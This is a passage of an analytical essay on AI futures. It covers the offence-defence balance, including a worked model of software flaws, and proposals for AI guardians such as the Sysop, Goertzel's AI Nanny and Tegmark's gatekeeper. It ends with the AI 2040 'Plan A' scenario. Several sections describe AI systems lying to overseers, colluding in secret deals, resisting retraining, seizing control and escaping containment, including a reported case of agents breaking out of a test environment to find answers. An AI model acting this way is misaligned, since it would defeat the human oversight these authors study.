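Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor destroys its target nine times out of ten. If each side fires 10, one missile gets through, and if each fires 1,000, 100 do. Increasing both sides' numbers always helps the attacker, unless the defender could build a solid wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure, but think defensive drones might be able to form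 such a wall because they can hover and coordinate.

They left pathogens to future work. Their second condition may not hold there, because nobody can list every possible germ and prepare a vaccine for each. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that is excellent at predicting proteins but can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker AI designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that finds attackers currently ahead in biosecurity. Buterin's air filters partly avoid the problem, because a filter traps an airborne virus whatever its genes are.

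### A program with 100 flaws

The pattern is clearest in software. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. An attacker and a defender search it, each with the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw he finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability *p* × (1 − *p*). His chance of having at least one usable flaw is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰⁰.

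| Chance of finding any given flaw | Usable flaws the attacker has on average | Chance that he has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 | about 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 | practically certain |
| 90 per cent | 9 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | about 10 per cent |

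At the top of the table, the program is fairly safe because the attacker finds hardly any flaws. In the middle, each side finds many flaws that the other misses, and the attacker needs only one. At the bottom, both sides find nearly every flaw, so the attacker finds few that the defender has missed. Better tools for both sides move the program down the table, which makes it less safe in the upper half and safer in the lower half.

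The example depends on several assumptions, and real software often violates them.

- The program has a fixed number of flaws. In reality programmers add new ones with every update, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. The number also matters. A country that relies on 100 such programs has 10,000 flaws, and even at 99.9 per cent the attacker would have about ten usable ones somewhere. To bring his chance back to 10 per cent, both sides would have to find 99.999 per cent.
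- The defender repairs each flaw at once. Many owners install repairs months late or never, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. On a machine that nobody updates, the attacker can use everything he finds.
- Both sides make the same effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations with weak security, points out that the result is relevant only if companies actually invest in defence. If a small hospital never looks for flaws, an attacker who finds just 5 per cent of them has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one. On the other hand, a defender who finds 99.9 per cent is about as safe against an attacker who finds every flaw as against one who merely keeps pace.
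- The two searches are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this helps the defender.

The attacker and defender in the example also search at the same time, whereas Buterin's developers have the advantage of searching before they release the program. If the defender had found half the flaws by the time the attacker could find one in a thousand, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw would be about 5 per cent. If the attacker had found half by the time the defender could find one in a thousand, the attacker would have about 50 usable flaws.

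### Whether the defences would be ready in time

The table supports the claim that defence can win, at least in software, but not that defence will be ready before someone uses the flaws in the middle rows. The time spent in those rows depends on how quickly both sides improve. If each side starts with odds of 1 to 999 of finding any given flaw, and those odds double every six months, they would reach 999 to 1 after about ten years. For more than six of those years, the attacker would have at least a 63 per cent chance of holding a usable flaw.

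A modest lead for the defender doesn't remove the danger. With a one-year lead at the same pace, the defender's odds would always be four times the attacker's, but the attacker would still have about 11 usable flaws at the worst moment. Keeping the attacker's chance below 10 per cent throughout would take a lead of about five years. If the odds doubled every month instead, the whole transition would take 20 months and the necessary lead would be about ten months. The pace is invented, but the example suggests that giving both sides better tools on the same day would be a poor way to introduce them. The example also matters for d/acc, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for finding software flaws may help attackers too.

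In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe worried that automated tools for finding flaws could help attackers most at first, and noted that forecasts of the balance have often been wrong. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had made defence much easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes further and questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for a government, but an author who describes a safe world without surveillance still needs defence to be ahead in it, and far ahead if a single successful attack would be a catastrophe.

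Physical protection takes longer than software protection, because an AI can improve software overnight but somebody has to make filters, fit them in hundreds of millions of buildings and pay for them. Buterin admits that avoiding central control makes many ordinary business models difficult, and he proposes new ways of funding projects that benefit everyone. In one of them, called deep funding, human jurors answer a small random sample of questions about which of two projects contributed more to some result, and the AI models that best match their answers fill in the rest. Deep funding might work well for open-source software, but it has never been used to fund anything on the scale of the world's ventilation systems.

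Buterin doesn't claim that the defences will be ready. He has expected superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, and he says his arguments grow stronger the longer it takes, and Kokotajlo agrees. He also thinks defence becomes unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, so he wants to slow down superintelligence, opposes a race between the United States and China, and worries about blanket hostility to open models. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as a sudden leap, perhaps in algorithms or nanotechnology, that lets its discoverer find all the other improvements first and take over everything. After such a leap, people would have only the protection they had already installed.

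## Futures guarded by benevolent AI

Buterin's worst case is a single AI that leaps ahead of every defence. The outcome would be very different if that AI were an *AI guardian*, with the standing task of protecting people, and many optimistic writers rely on this possibility. A guardian has to judge what people are doing and step in, whereas an air filter works without knowing who released the virus. So it matters what a guardian can see, what it may do, what it must leave alone, and how it treats someone building a forbidden weapon or a rival AI.

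### The Minds of the Culture

Iain M. Banks set many of his science-fiction novels in the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people scattered across the galaxy. AIs called Minds control its starships and often its huge artificial worlds. In his essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes a society with no laws. Anyone may propose a vote on anything, machines usually carry out the result, and people who behave badly don't get invited to parties.

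In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, a murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again. He can't refuse the drone. *Why the Culture Wins* (Sci Phi Journal, 2017) points out that a society that can assign one to anybody hardly needs a criminal justice system. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis) cites a scene from *The Player of Games* in which a citizen explains that it is hard to get away with anything when everybody has a terminal, a personal communication device.

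In Banks's Culture, would-be tyrants mostly end up playing elaborate games in virtual reality. If one leaves to make himself emperor of a less advanced planet, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations follows him and does whatever it thinks appropriate. People may leave the Culture for good, but they lose its technology. An AI that turns out badly can choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. Banks also expects machines that copy themselves without limit to appear now and then, and thinks wiser AIs would make small changes to the machines' software and befriend them.

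In Iain M. Banks's Culture, a slap-drone follows a murderer to prevent another killing, but it would come too late if the first attack released a plague. To prevent such an attack, the Culture relies on people having little reason to kill and on machines too far ahead of people to be surprised by them. It also relies on the good nature of the Minds, its superintelligent AIs. Other AIs design them to enjoy existence, and Banks thinks any self-respecting AI would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself. This works in a novel but gives no reason to expect the first real superintelligence to have the same tastes.

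### An operating system for the solar system

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky proposed a stricter guardian, a friendly superintelligence that he hoped would become the "Sysop", short for system operator, of the whole solar system. People could do as they liked with any matter they owned, within limits. If someone tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at your house, the controls would return an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would also stop anyone from creating a conscious AI to torment it. Yudkowsky hoped that people would otherwise not notice the Sysop. The institute that published the proposal later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now wants a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

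Yudkowsky's case for a Sysop began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in many independent communities. He thought such a world would go wrong whether attack or defence was stronger. If attack was stronger, one aggressive community could conquer the others. If defence was stronger, a ruler could create and torture trillions of victims, and the kind of perfect defences Buterin hopes for would keep rescuers out.

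Yudkowsky also thought that if new superintelligences kept appearing, one would eventually be hostile, just as someone turning over a deck of cards eventually reaches the ace of spades. If each new AI had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one hostile AI among 1,000.

He insisted that the AI, not its programmers, should choose between a Sysop and many independent communities, after working out facts such as whether it is unsafe to rely on a single guardian. The AI would then be deciding whether to become that guardian, and letting it do so is reasonable only for someone already sure of its honesty and judgement.

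Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as tax and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would each be a singleton. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security while people pursued their own aims. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form some kind of singleton.

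### A nanny for two hundred years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for a temporary AI guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His example of the danger it would protect against was an alliance between terrorists and a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists. He compared the guardian to government, which he thought offensive but necessary.

Goertzel's nanny would be "mildly superhuman", by which he meant perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, and would control robots, factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. Its built-in goals would include:

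- hardly ever changing its own goals, and not making itself rapidly more intelligent
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
- avoiding anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- listening to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals
- handing over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

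Goertzel admitted that 200 years was arbitrary. The aim was to give people time to work out how to create much greater intelligence safely, and he had no idea what should happen afterwards. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that prevents superintelligence forever.

### Tegmark's guardians

Three of the twelve futures in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) have AI guardians. One is the "gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another one while interfering as little as possible. It would begin by spreading ideas that discourage such research. If that failed, it would distract the researchers, sabotage their work or erase their memories of it. Tegmark thinks the gatekeeper would hold back technological progress forever.

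The "protector god" looks after human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It must allow some preventable suffering so that people feel in control of their lives. The "benevolent dictator" rules openly and divides the world into sectors for different ways of life, such as religion, art or wilderness. People can move between sectors, but nobody in any sector may harm others, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. Everyone wears a bracelet that lets the AI watch, punish, sedate or kill them. According to Tegmark, most people are content with this.

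In two of his other futures, humans stay in charge by keeping a superintelligence captive or by running a police state that bans AI research. In three, people have no guardian and live under strong property rights, without private property, or with only simple technology. In the rest, AIs kill people, replace them gently or keep a few as zoo animals, or humanity destroys itself before it builds a superintelligence.

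### A treaty that enforces itself

In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), an American company discovers that its best AI, Agent-4, has been lying. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of AIs that are easier to understand. By July 2028 the latest, Safer-4, is superintelligent and does what its American overseers want. China's DeepCent-2 is nearly as capable but doesn't care about China or anyone else.

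DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in which Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space, DeepCent-2 gets the rest, and Safer-4 may do roughly as it likes with Earth. For a slightly larger share, DeepCent-2 would even let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. The two AIs then write a public peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about the real bargain, but DeepCent-2 tells its own government only about the treaty. The Chinese government eventually falls in a coup.

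The AIs design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements. It is built to uphold the treaty regardless of any later order or attempt to retrain it. Factories begin to make chips that can run only treaty-abiding AIs, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace. The countries don't have to find every chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run the new AIs, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a war against its own AIs. Scher and colleagues' treaty, by contrast, requires inspectors to find clusters of little more than 16 chips.

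This deals very well with the danger of war between great powers, one of Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerabilities. It does much less about lone attackers, who are a real danger in this world because an earlier model, Safer-3, could plan the release of a mirror organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. A smaller superhuman version of Safer-4 is already public, so either its refusals or its owners would have to stop a poisoner.

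In *AI 2027*, the AI's owners are a committee of technology executives and government officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues' summary calls this a takeover by the committee, which "thankfully" uses its power in a largely good way. The later scenario *AI 2040* goes further by putting nuclear weapons under AI control.

The guardian AIs differ most in how they would respond to someone making a plague at home and to someone building a rival superintelligence. Some of these responses are inferred from the guardians' stated duties.

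| Guardian | The plague-maker | The builder of a rival AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture Minds | Machines probably notice, and a drone follows him | The Minds befriend the AI, redesign it or exile it |
| Sysop | His equipment stops obeying him | His computer refuses to run an AI that would harm others |
| AI Nanny | Robots or police stop him early | The nanny stops him until the handover |
| Gatekeeper | It does nothing | He meets distraction, sabotage or lost memories |
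| Protector god | He fails through apparent bad luck | He probably fails in the same way |
| Benevolent dictator | His bracelet sedates him, or worse | He gets the same treatment |
| Consensus-1 | The treaty mainly concerns states, so other AIs must stop him | The new chips won't run his AI |

### The argument for a guardian

Goertzel based his case on the claims that nobody can stop technology, that small groups can do more and more harm with fewer resources, and that people will become less and less able to monitor it all. He added that a nanny is easier to build than a safe and far greater intelligence, and that a permanent halt to progress would be bad. A general version of the argument needs four premises:

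1. Threats can develop faster than human institutions can respond.
2. Only an AI can keep up with them.
3. People can give a guardian a narrow task.
4. The guardian will keep to that task.

The claim about speed is strongest for cyberattacks and rival AIs, which could do their damage in minutes or days. It is weaker for disease, because an epidemic takes weeks to spread and filters already installed in buildings work without a quick response. Hanson also could find no data for Goertzel's belief that small groups are becoming more dangerous.

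If a threat does move that quickly, people could still make the decisions themselves and use AI only for advice. American leaders try this in *AI 2027*, with superhuman reports ready on almost any question, but by mid-2028 the AIs on both sides are in effect steering the negotiations while humans go through the formalities. People who follow an adviser's recommendations within minutes, because they can't check them and dare not wait, have given up most of the decision. So the case for needing AI in the emergency seems fairly good. The case for giving one AI permanent control is weaker, because a machine could be allowed to freeze a suspicious laboratory for a day and leave the next step to a judge.

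### Whether "prevent catastrophe" can stay narrow

The gatekeeper has the narrowest task of these guardians, and it would not stop someone from making a plague. Stopping them would require a broader duty, but a duty to "prevent catastrophe" could cover a great deal, because nearly any research might turn out to be dangerous.

Suppose 10,000 research projects a year, mostly in biology, each have a one in a million chance of leading to a global catastrophe. Together they would cause about one catastrophe every hundred years. A guardian AI ordered to allow no more than one every thousand years would have to stop or closely supervise nine out of ten of these projects, although almost all of them would be harmless. The numbers are invented, but whenever there are many projects and even a single disaster is unacceptable, a guardian that follows its orders has to interfere with a lot of harmless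 work.

A guardian AI could interfere less if it could see more. The Sysop doesn't need to ban physics, because it controls all the matter involved and can wait until someone aims a laser. A guardian that only read published papers would have to act much earlier, perhaps by forbidding the research. A guardian with few rules therefore needs very good surveillance, even if it never shows itself. Bostrom's barely noticeable enforcer would invade privacy as much as his panopticon, though it would interfere less with what people do.

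Waiting until the last moment doesn't work for every danger. A published recipe for a plague is hard to withdraw, which may be why Tegmark's gatekeeper resorts to erasing memories. A rival superintelligence might be unstoppable by the time it was obviously a threat. To prevent these dangers, even an all-seeing guardian would have to act against people who had not yet done anything harmful.

The guardian's task could also grow, because it can't prevent anything if someone switches it off. Goertzel orders his nanny to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job. Read literally, that might cover private encryption, which would hide activity from it, or better tools for checking what AIs are thinking. A politician who campaigned to shut it down would be an obstacle too. One objector raised Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to seek power and resources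 whatever their goals. Goertzel replied that the argument applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and that his nanny would have none. But he had given the nanny the goal of staying more powerful than anyone else for 200 years, so it would seek power even without rivals.

The best safeguard in Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" proposal is a rule against doing anything a strong majority would oppose. It would rule out mass arrests but do little to protect an unpopular minority, and frightened majorities have approved harsh measures before. The nanny would also have to guess what people would think of plans it had not told them about.

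Limiting the guardian's powers may be more practical than limiting its goal. A system that could halt orders for genetic material, disconnect a data centre and alert the police, but had no robots or weapons, would find it harder to take over the world in the name of preventing catastrophe. But it would also be much less useful against a rival superintelligence, one of the main dangers the Sysop and the gatekeeper are meant to prevent.

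### Whether it would keep to the task

Goertzel thought people feared that an AI nanny would abuse its power because they imagined it as human. Power corrupts people, he argued, but a system built to pursue certain goals has no reason to drop them. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that the tendency to abuse power comes from human evolution. They were probably right that an AI needn't have a tyrant's ambitions, but the more immediate difficulty is giving it the intended goals.

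The argument has become weaker on this point since 2011. Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to have goals written explicitly by its designers, as in the systems he worked on. He conceded that a nanny might be much harder to make if its designers didn't understand well how it worked. Today's leading AI systems are closer to that harder case. Developers train them on enormous amounts of data instead of writing goals into the code, and Amodei describes the results as unpredictable. According to GreaterWrong's *nanny ai*, the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of creating a friendly superintelligence. If they were right, Goertzel's nanny can't be a stopgap while people work on those problems.

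*AI 2027* illustrates how hard it would be to tell whether an AI's goals were right. By the time Safer-4 arrives, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe, and the human researchers know they would discover any mistake too late. Consensus-1 is a compromise between American and Chinese AIs in both of the scenario's endings, but because its makers' goals differ, it releases the germs in only one. People in that ending think all is well until the germs take effect.

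A guardian that will not let anyone change its goals adds to the danger. The lock on Consensus-1 is useful because neither government can quietly order it to ignore the treaty, but the same lock would protect a mistake in the treaty just as firmly. When a critic raised this objection to the nanny, Goertzel called it a tough problem without a perfect solution. He thought the nanny's duty to listen to suggestions would help, though he admitted that it might misinterpret that duty too. He recommended getting to know the nanny well before giving it much power, and argued that it only had to be better than the alternatives. That comparison is fair, but it depends on how likely the other dangers are, and a guardian locked into a mistake could be worse than most of them.

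### One guardian or several

Bostrom says that with a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket". If one country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can emigrate, competitors can overtake it, and reformers can point to better places. Under a bad singleton, these things would happen only if it allowed them. Even a well-meaning guardian would be a single point of failure, because any blind spot an attacker found would be a gap in the whole world's protection.

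Several guardians could check one another. Suppose three of them examine each suspicious project, each judges wrongly one time in 100, and they stop a project only when at least two judge it dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, they will let through about three in 10,000 attackers' projects and stop about three in 10,000 innocent ones.

The guardians' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because companies use similar training data and methods and increasingly use one AI to help build the next. If half of each guardian's mistakes came from a flaw they all shared, the group would be wrong about one time in 200, and adding another thirty guardians would hardly help. An attacker with his own copy of a guardian might also be able to search it for the shared flaw.

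The fictional scenario *AI 2027* gives an example of guardians that fail together. Researchers who suspect Agent-4 take frozen copies of it, isolate them and ask each one the same questions. Although the copies can't communicate, they all claim that their technique is too complicated for humans to understand, because that is the simplest lie. The researchers expose them only by asking detailed follow-up questions, to which the copies invent contradictory answers. The method seems sound. Similar AIs can independently choose the same lie, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are telling the truth, but contradictions over details strongly suggest that some of them are not.

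Using different AIs as guardians would reduce the flaws they share, but they could still conspire. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 come from rival countries, want different things and don't trust each other, yet they secretly agree on how to divide the resources of space. The Americans at least know about the deal, because Safer-4 is loyal to them. But China's leaders had suspected a trick when the Americans warned them earlier that DeepCent-2 was dangerous. One loyal guardian is therefore not enough unless everyone else has reason to trust it.

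Several guardians might also come into conflict, which would bring back the arms races that a singleton could prevent. But Bostrom says a singleton can contain many independent agents, so a group of guardians bound by common rules could count as a singleton if nobody inside or outside the group could break the rules.

Whether several guardians are safer than one also depends on the offence-defence balance. Three are much safer than one if two honest guardians can contain a third that turns on people. But if a single guardian could release a plague before the others reacted, each extra guardian would add to the risk. If each independently had a one in 100 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of three did so would be almost 3 per cent. In that case, three guardians with the powers Goertzel gives his nanny would be more dangerous than one. It would be safer to let each guardian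 raise an alarm alone, but to require the agreement of a second, built by a different team, before any of them could command robots or laboratories.

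## AI 2040: Plan A, a future that combines the remedies

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a second scenario, this time recommending what people should do. *AI 2040: Plan A* uses surveillance, defensive technology and AI guardians at different stages of one story, and it is probably the most detailed hopeful future that also deals with attackers. They call it "the least bad plan we currently know of" in *AI 2040*, the announcement from their research group, the AI Futures Project.

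Scott Alexander, who contributed a little to the new scenario, explains its rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else pursues their own interests and cheats when that helps them. Without a deal, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030. Instead, the American president makes an agreement with China in 2029, other countries join, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Even so, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2033. A few years later only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, though everyone receives a generous dividend from the government.

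### The layers of protection

The agreement starts with chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. Both governments tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check. Existing chips are harder to control, but most are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that governments could find 98.5 per cent of them. The owners then have to move these chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors can see how the chips are used.

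Both countries then adopt a shared limit on how capable AI may be and raise it at the same time. In the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts while billions of AIs work on alignment. Nobody has to trust these AIs yet, because their data centres have such slow connections to the outside that copying an AI's weights out would take decades, guards search visitors for memory sticks, and AIs from rival companies watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Alexander says these measures would not contain a true superintelligence. It is also uncertain whether they would contain an expert-level AI. The OpenAI agents that probably broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had used previously unknown software flaws to escape from a closed test environment, apparently to look for the test's answers. But the scenario's data centres would have far better security,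 and nobody would be racing to release the next model.

The companies publish how they train their models, including live logs from their research data centres, so that scientists and rivals can spot anything dangerous. They do not publish the weights, and the agreement bans new advanced open-weight models. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that month, Kokotajlo explained that without the weights, terrorists could use the AIs through a company's service but couldn't retrain them to stop refusing dangerous requests. He would combine these refusals with heavy spending on protection, much as in Buterin's d/acc.

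In the scenario, governments also confine AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor, because the technology that cures cancer could help someone make a bioweapon or mirror bacteria. This also prevents an arms race through economic growth. If the American and Chinese economies started equal and grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years.

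The last step comes around 2040, when researchers are very sure they have solved alignment. Governments then give AI final control over the most dangerous decisions, including the use of nuclear weapons. Elected leaders still make ordinary policy, but if someone seized power and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI would refuse. Alexander reasons that by then the remaining dangers, such as war or a broken agreement, come from people. With those under control, he sees no hurry and would let the AIs wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if they needed the time.

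### What Kokotajlo concedes

Among the problems that superintelligence creates, Kokotajlo worries most about loss of control over AI, followed by the concentration of power, a third world war and mass unemployment. Misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states comes fifth. He expects defenders to stop most of these attackers because the defenders will have more money and better AI. He makes an exception for biology, where a single terrorist with a well-designed pathogen might be very hard or even impossible to stop.

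He admits that his answer to misuse is perhaps "even less satisfying" than his others, and attributes this to misuse being fifth on his list of problems. That order makes sense for someone who thinks that AI is more likely than not to turn on people under present conditions. But it also affects the plan's design. Publishing research and spreading AI among many companies are remedies for the first two problems, and both could make misuse worse.

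He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues think there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt the plan or something like it. If these judgements are right, which nobody can check, the chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids total catastrophe is between about 4 and 17 per cent.

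His greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. He also thinks publishing all the research is probably the plan's least likely part, and he now wishes the American government in the story had regulated its own companies before approaching China.

Some of his confidence comes from role-playing games in which people play presidents, company heads and AIs. His group has run about 100, and in around ten of them the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In roughly two, governments held back computing power without learning much about alignment, then a new administration let the companies race, and AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.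 The games help identify ways the plan might fail, but they give little idea of how likely failure is.

Three or four of the games that began without an agreement ended in a situation that no one had planned. Governments had closed most of the data centres, one or two governments were running secret projects on smuggled chips, and an escaped AI was moving from laptop to laptop to avoid the police. The AI had too little computing power to improve itself quickly and needed people to hide it. Time ran out before there was a clear winner, but Kokotajlo said he would never bet too heavily against the smartest mind on the planet.

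### The hidden chips

The missing 1.5 per cent of chips matters most if a government collects them in one place. Kokotajlo's group considered a case in which the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. That estimate is one reason the plan has a deadline.

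Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks the hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should also think that the big open projects could do it in a few months. If so, the present race is more dangerous than most people believe, and the case for an agreement is stronger. He is right that hidden chips are a poor reason to prefer a race. But under the agreement, only the open projects would hold back. Kokotajlo would adjust their speed to keep them ahead, although he recognises that the hidden project would probably be stealing their progress, so speeding up would help it too.

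A cluster too small for superintelligence could still produce dangerous models. Scher and colleagues' treaty would limit each training run to 10²⁴ operations, which their 16 H100 chips would take two years to perform. Kokotajlo speaks of a covert cluster of 100,000 chips, which would need less than three hours if they were H100s and worked as efficiently. A secret project could train many models this large that don't refuse harmful requests. Hidden chips are mainly dangerous in the hands of states, but a thief or a disloyal employee could pass a model on to a lone attacker.

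### Cheaper training and published methods

Like Scher and colleagues, Alexander warns that training may one day become cheap enough to produce dangerous AI on ordinary academic equipment. At that point nobody could check whether others were keeping the agreement. He thinks preventing this altogether might require authoritarian measures or much slower economic growth, so Kokotajlo's group would rather finish the work before the problem becomes urgent.

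The time available depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose that training a model able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen takes 10²⁷ operations in 2030. Sixteen H100s would need 2,000 years to train it. If the computation required fell by a factor of three every year, as in the research that Scher and colleagues cite, then from about 2036 the same 16 chips could train it in two years. If it fell by a factor of three only every two years, they could not do so until around 2042 or 2043, after the scenario's superintelligence has arrived. The 10²⁷ figure is invented, and better chips would bring both dates forward, but slower progress in methods could still make a large difference.

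Publishing every method makes this harder. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers who can share their results freely will probably find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres won't prevent this. He wants governments to treat advanced AI research much as they treat the details of military radar or nuclear weapons, by requiring researchers to have security clearance and making it a serious crime to pass on what they know.

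Defenders of the scenario answered that the countries in the agreement do try to slow improvements in methods, and that most of the progress comes from adding chips. One of them, writing for the AI Futures Project, said that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. The project might accept such restrictions if there were enough political support and a way to limit the damage.

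Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could run it without the other noticing, and the agreement might collapse. The choice between publishing research and keeping it secret therefore depends partly on whom one fears more. Publication allows rivals to catch a cheating company or state, while secrecy would keep a dangerous method from terrorists for longer. Kokotajlo ranks terrorists fifth, so he chooses publication. Someone who thought engineered plagues were the greatest danger might choose secrecy.

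### Settling disputes

The agreement contains few rules for handling disagreements between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how an AI might learn new skills while doing its job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but the Americans are alarmed because developers could no longer be sure that the model people were using was the same one they had tested. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

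A post on LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, takes this episode as evidence that half of the deal is missing. Its author notes that treaties are usually meant to narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to do. If the only procedure is for presidents to shout at each other, he expects something like the Cuban Missile Crisis at regular intervals.

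Each side can threaten to destroy the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo suggests two ways to arrange this. New chips could stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's home territory. If the agreement broke down, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

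Tom Davidson doubts that this would deter cheating as well as nuclear weapons deter attack. A country that punished a cheater would lose its own data centres in return and might wreck its economy, so it might prefer to let the cheating pass. Kokotajlo replies that he wants the punishing country to lose a lot, since otherwise governments would use the threat in quarrels about tariffs. The LessWrong post raises the harder problem that the only warning of a dangerous leap in AI might be a panel of experts who disagree, whereas radar can detect incoming missiles. It also raises the worry that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips could destroy everyone's chips to get ahead.

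One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how many rules to include, would welcome a better design, and still thought the arrangement was significantly better than having none. That may be true, but it is little reassurance to a government that must leave a growing part of its economy vulnerable to a rival. The post's author also doubts that China would see a need for the arrangement, because it leads in many other industries and was, by his estimate, only about eight months behind in AI.

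### Whether counting chips is surveillance

The plan is much milder than Bostrom's freedom tags, and Kokotajlo rejects the charge that it would create a surveillance state. He says about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, so governments would never have to track down people's laptops. He also denies proposing a global regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, because the duty to publish applies only to research.

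The LessWrong post does not accept any of this as a guarantee. It argues that the plan would make everything AIs read and write in these data centres physically available to governments in readable form. This goes far beyond counting chips, because if nearly all work, advice and political planning passes through the chips, access to them is access to almost everything. The post asks readers to imagine a government with access to every file on their computers.

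Kokotajlo's group proposes that companies keep no record of some customers' conversations. According to the post, this promise would cover computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. A weaker version would cover another 100 million, and a further 100 billion would have no promise. Only about a thousandth of the total would then have any such protection. The author thinks even this could easily disappear, because the agreement includes no penalty for governments that ignore it. Another commenter argued in the replies that China would have every reason to accept the whole plan except its privacy rules.

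One of the scenario's authors answered that the plan would still work if far more conversations were private, and that surveillance would be worse under any alternative short of shutting AI down. Others noted that the American government can already, in theory, read what people type into the leading chatbots, and that companies in many countries might compete to offer better privacy. The plan may therefore lead to no more surveillance than would happen anyway, but whether it amounts to a surveillance state would depend on the rules for reading what the chips are doing, which the governments could change later.

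More privacy would also make misuse harder to detect. A company that keeps no records can block one dangerous question but might miss a customer who spreads a weapon project over hundreds of harmless-looking ones. As a compromise, a commenter suggested that a program warn users when it will keep a conversation about something like bioweapons, and delete the record if the conversation turns out to be harmless.

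### What a lone attacker would face

The plan protects much better against companies and governments than against one person with a pathogen. The table rates each layer on the assumption that governments carry out the plan as intended.

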